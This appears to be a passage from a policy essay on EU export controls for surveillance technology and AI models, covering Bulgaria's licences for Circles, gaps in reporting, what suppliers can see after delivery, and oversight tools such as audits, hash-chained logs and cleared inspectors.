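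In June, Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) revealed some of what the ministry had withheld. It drew on leaked licences, according to The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression*. The licences name Circles, an affiliate of NSO Group, as the exporter of phone-tracking and interception tools to intelligence agencies in Azerbaijan, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and at least a dozen other countries between 2018 and 2023. Human Rights Watch could not get records for 2025 or 2026, according to The Record, so it is unclear what Circles has sold since.

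More than a year of formal requests failed to reveal the exporter's name, which became known through a leak. Even the leaked licences are evidence only of what Bulgaria permitted, and they don't show whose phones were tapped.

### The January 2024 reporting guidelines

Human Rights Watch blames much of this obscurity on guidelines that the Commission and the member states agreed on in January 2024. The EU's export regulation requires an annual public report on cyber-surveillance items, covering the number of applications by item, the member states that received them, the destinations and the decisions. But under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines setting out the methodology for data gathering and processing* (2024), member states report items and destinations separately, and the public report gives only an EU-wide total for decisions.

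When a state reports the items, destinations and decisions for export applications in separate tables, readers can't match them up. Suppose a state receives two applications, one for spyware and one for an interception system. One is for Norway and the other for Azerbaijan, and the state refuses one of them. Readers can't tell from the tables whether Azerbaijan got spyware, an interception system or nothing.

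According to the guidelines, the tables are separate because combining them could breach exporters' confidentiality and undercut decisions to restrict exports. For example, if a company saw that another country had refused to sell spyware to a certain government, it might offer to supply that government. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies exported these items that combined figures might identify the companies. Human Rights Watch answers that the regulation does not require company names but does require the rest of the information to be public.

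The Commission is right that readers could sometimes guess the company, but the Bulgarian ministry's website already listed Circles as a licensed exporter. The destinations of its products were secret, even though the regulation's reporting rules were supposed to reveal them.

Human Rights Watch wants states to go further and report the exporter, end user, destination, value and outcome of every application. In SIPRI's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, Brockmann (2026) agrees that publishing approvals and denials can improve oversight of the market for hacking tools. But full and immediate publication could do harm. Ukraine is among the destinations in Bulgaria's figures, and Russia would have wanted to know what Ukrainian agencies were buying. A two-year delay would remove some of that danger and hardly slow publication, since the Commission did not publish its figures for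 2022 until January 2025.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the newest figures, which cover 2024. EU states received 320 applications that year to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. Of these applications, 233 were for telecoms interception systems. States granted 293 licences and refused 13, or about 4% of decisions. The low refusal rate might mean that officials are careless, or that companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing which destinations the refusals concerned.

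The Commission also reports 415 full-time staff, 1,353 compliance audits and 144 penalties for all dual-use exports. It gives no figure for checks on how foreign customers used what they bought.

The guidelines could change after an evaluation of the regulation, which the European Commission announced on 25 June in *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). A public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October and included the catch-all for cyber-surveillance, according to the Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. There appear to be no findings yet. The findings may not favour more openness, because the evaluation will also examine whether the rules burden trade and hold back European companies, according to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs.

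### What the supplier can see

Even perfect export statistics would not show what happens after delivery. What anyone can see then depends largely on where the software runs. The table shows the usual position for four forms of supply, though a contract can change some of the entries. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

| Form of supply | Who sees the queries | Who can cut access | What secrecy prevents |
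|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the customer's own servers | The customer, and the supplier only if the customer sends it logs | The customer; the supplier can withhold updates or let a licence key expire | Soldiers may not be allowed to tell the supplier how they use it |
| Cloud service | The customer; the provider sees accounts and volumes, and sometimes content | The provider, often within hours | Privacy promises can stop the provider from looking, and secrecy laws from telling |
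| Model inside another company's product | Whoever runs the servers, which may not be the model's developer | Whoever runs the servers; the developer may be able to withhold new versions | Each company may know only its own part, and classified networks can shut out both |
| Freely downloadable weights | Only the user | Nobody, once the user has a copy | The user has no supplier to report to |

#### Own servers and the cloud

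If the Brno company's platform runs on the port city's own servers, the company may learn about the army's takeover only by accident. It might have nothing to investigate until someone calls a support engineer to ask how to import 40,000 faces at once.

A cloud provider is better placed to see end use, but Microsoft's dispute over the Israeli military's use of Azure showed how much a promise of customer privacy can limit a review. A provider might see from billing records that a customer has started to store ten times as much audio, but it can't tell from them whether the audio is a university's lecture archive or other people's phone calls.

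The law can also forbid a provider from sharing what it knows. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Regional Court of Bonn decided a case in June 2025 in which a person had asked a service provider whether American agencies had accessed their data. The provider answered that American secrecy law barred it from saying, and the court accepted this defence. A traveller who asked a cloud company whether an army had searched for her face might get the same answer.

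A supplier has the most power to notice and stop misuse when its software runs in the cloud, but a licensing authority may have no say, because states differ in how they apply export controls to software that the customer never downloads. WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025) reports SIPRI's warning that the resulting gaps could enable human rights violations.

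#### Embedded models

A developer may know little about how its model is used. The clearest example comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

Amodei had an obvious interest in distancing his company from the strike, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But it fits the California court's finding that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. It suggests that a developer can be unable to say, three months later, whether its model contributed to one of the most closely examined strikes of the war, though it is not evidence that Claude had no part. His reassurance about human decisions is also weaker, because without that knowledge he could not have checked it for this strike.

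Palantir, which makes Maven, and the Pentagon may both know more. A person harmed by such a system would have to find out which of the three organisations had the evidence, and all three could have reasons not to share it.

The same problem could arise with European agencies. Europol, the EU border agency Frontex, French intelligence and several German state police forces already use Palantir's Gotham platform, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The developer of a language model inside such a platform might not know which agency had sent a query, or whether it concerned burglary or espionage.

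#### Downloadable weights

Developers of freely downloadable models depend almost entirely on users' own disclosures to learn how the models are used. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military purposes, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Reuters could discover this because the researchers had published papers about it. An army that did the same work without publishing would probably go unnoticed. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take back the copy.

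### Certificates and checks after delivery

In an end-user certificate, the buyer declares who will use a product and for what, and usually promises not to pass it on. The certificate is cheap and lets the buyer keep almost everything secret. Its weakness is that the authority learns about the intended use from the buyer, who has the most reason to describe it favourably.

The Circles case suggests that end-use documents are a weak safeguard. TechNadu's *Bulgaria Let Circles Export Surveillance Tech to Repressive Regimes* describes a process that relied on these documents and on information received through official channels. The documents give the intended use as preventing crime and terrorism, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. A government that regards its critics as terrorists could sincerely state that purpose and still use the technology against them.

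A more specific certificate would be more useful. The port city's police could declare that only they would use the face search, only in criminal investigations, and only with their own list of wanted people. This would not stop the army from walking into the control room, but if it did, the Czech authorities could cite a clear breach when they refused the next update.

Governments already check some exports after delivery. The United States runs three end-use monitoring programmes by law, according to IANSA (2022), a network of groups that campaign on small arms. Under one, Blue Lantern, the State Department checks arms that companies sell directly to foreign buyers. Under another, Golden Sentry, the Defense Department checks arms that the US government sells.

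These checks suit weapons better than software. An inspector can count the rifles in a crate and compare their serial numbers with a list. The same inspector could confirm that the face-search software is installed at police headquarters and still miss a second copy in an army barracks. Seeing the software on a screen also wouldn't reveal whom an officer had searched for. SIPRI points out that enforcing controls on software transfers takes skills such as digital forensics, which licensing authorities may lack.

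A software check also exposes more of a buyer's secrets than a rifle count does, because an army's search history reveals whom it suspects. Few armies at war would show that to a foreign official, even one from a friendly country.

### Audit rights and protected logs

A contract can give the supplier a right to audit the customer. The Brno company could reserve the right to examine the platform's settings and search history once a year, or within a week of a credible allegation. The company would then have the kind of access to a customer's files that Microsoft's reviewers lacked.

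But an audit by the supplier would itself intrude on privacy, because the company's staff would see the names and photographs of thousands of people whom the police had searched for, most of whom had done nothing wrong. The supplier also has a financial reason not to find a breach by its largest customer. An independent auditor who reported only whether the customer had kept to the agreed uses would reduce both problems. The army could still refuse to admit the auditor, and the company would then have to decide whether to stop supplying the army.

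Every kind of inspection depends on records that the user has not altered, which a protected log can provide. For each search, the software records the time, the operator, the list searched, the score, and what the soldier did next. It also computes a hash, a short string that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the data. The new hash is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *H* is the hash function and *e*ₙ is the latest entry, so each hash depends on every entry before it.

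Every evening, the army sends the latest hash of its search log to a court or regulator. The recipient can't learn anything useful about the searches from the hash. But if an officer later deletes an embarrassing search, the hash computed from the altered log will no longer match the one the recipient holds.

The method reveals changes to the log but not entries that were false when made. An operator can type "routine check" beside a search for a journalist, or photograph the screen and run the face through another service. It is unclear whether any army keeps such a log for its face searches.

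A detailed log is also dangerous if the enemy captures it, because it would show where the checkpoints were and whom the army was looking for. The army could encrypt the entries at each checkpoint so that only the inspecting body has the key to read them. That protects travellers as well as soldiers, but the army has to trust the inspecting body not to lose the key.

### Inspectors with security clearance

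An inspector with clearance could read the log without making it public, and would not have to read all of it. Suppose soldiers run 10,000 face searches in a month and 100 of them have nothing to do with security. An inspector who checks 300 searches at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 100. If only ten searches are improper, the chance falls to about 26%. A monthly sample would therefore probably uncover frequent misuse, but could easily miss a single officer with a private motive.

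The inspector would also need the file behind each search, since they could not tell from a photograph and a score why anyone wanted the name. At 20 minutes each, 300 files would take 100 hours, which one person could manage each month. The numbers would differ for a targeting system, where each case may involve drone footage and intercepted messages.

Britain has some experience of this kind of oversight. Its Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a staff of inspectors, examines how the intelligence agencies and other public bodies use surveillance powers, and publishes an annual report. In 2019, court documents revealed that the commissioner had found that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, was handling some surveillance data unlawfully. MI5 had known about the problem for more than a year before telling him. This suggests that secret agencies can work under inspection,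 but that inspectors may still depend on the agencies to report their own breaches.

This kind of inspection reveals less secret information than publication or a supplier's audit, but the public has to trust an inspector whose evidence it cannot see. Inspectors who work with the same officers for years may also become too sympathetic to them. Fixed terms would help, and so would a requirement to publish how many searches were inspected and how many were found improper.

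A government can pass a law imposing an inspector on its own army but not on a foreign customer's, and few armies would give another country's inspector the necessary clearance. An exporting government could instead license the sale only if the buyer has its own independent inspector with access to a protected log. Some governments would appoint a loyalist, so the licensing authority would have to judge the inspector's independence as well as the buyer's promises.
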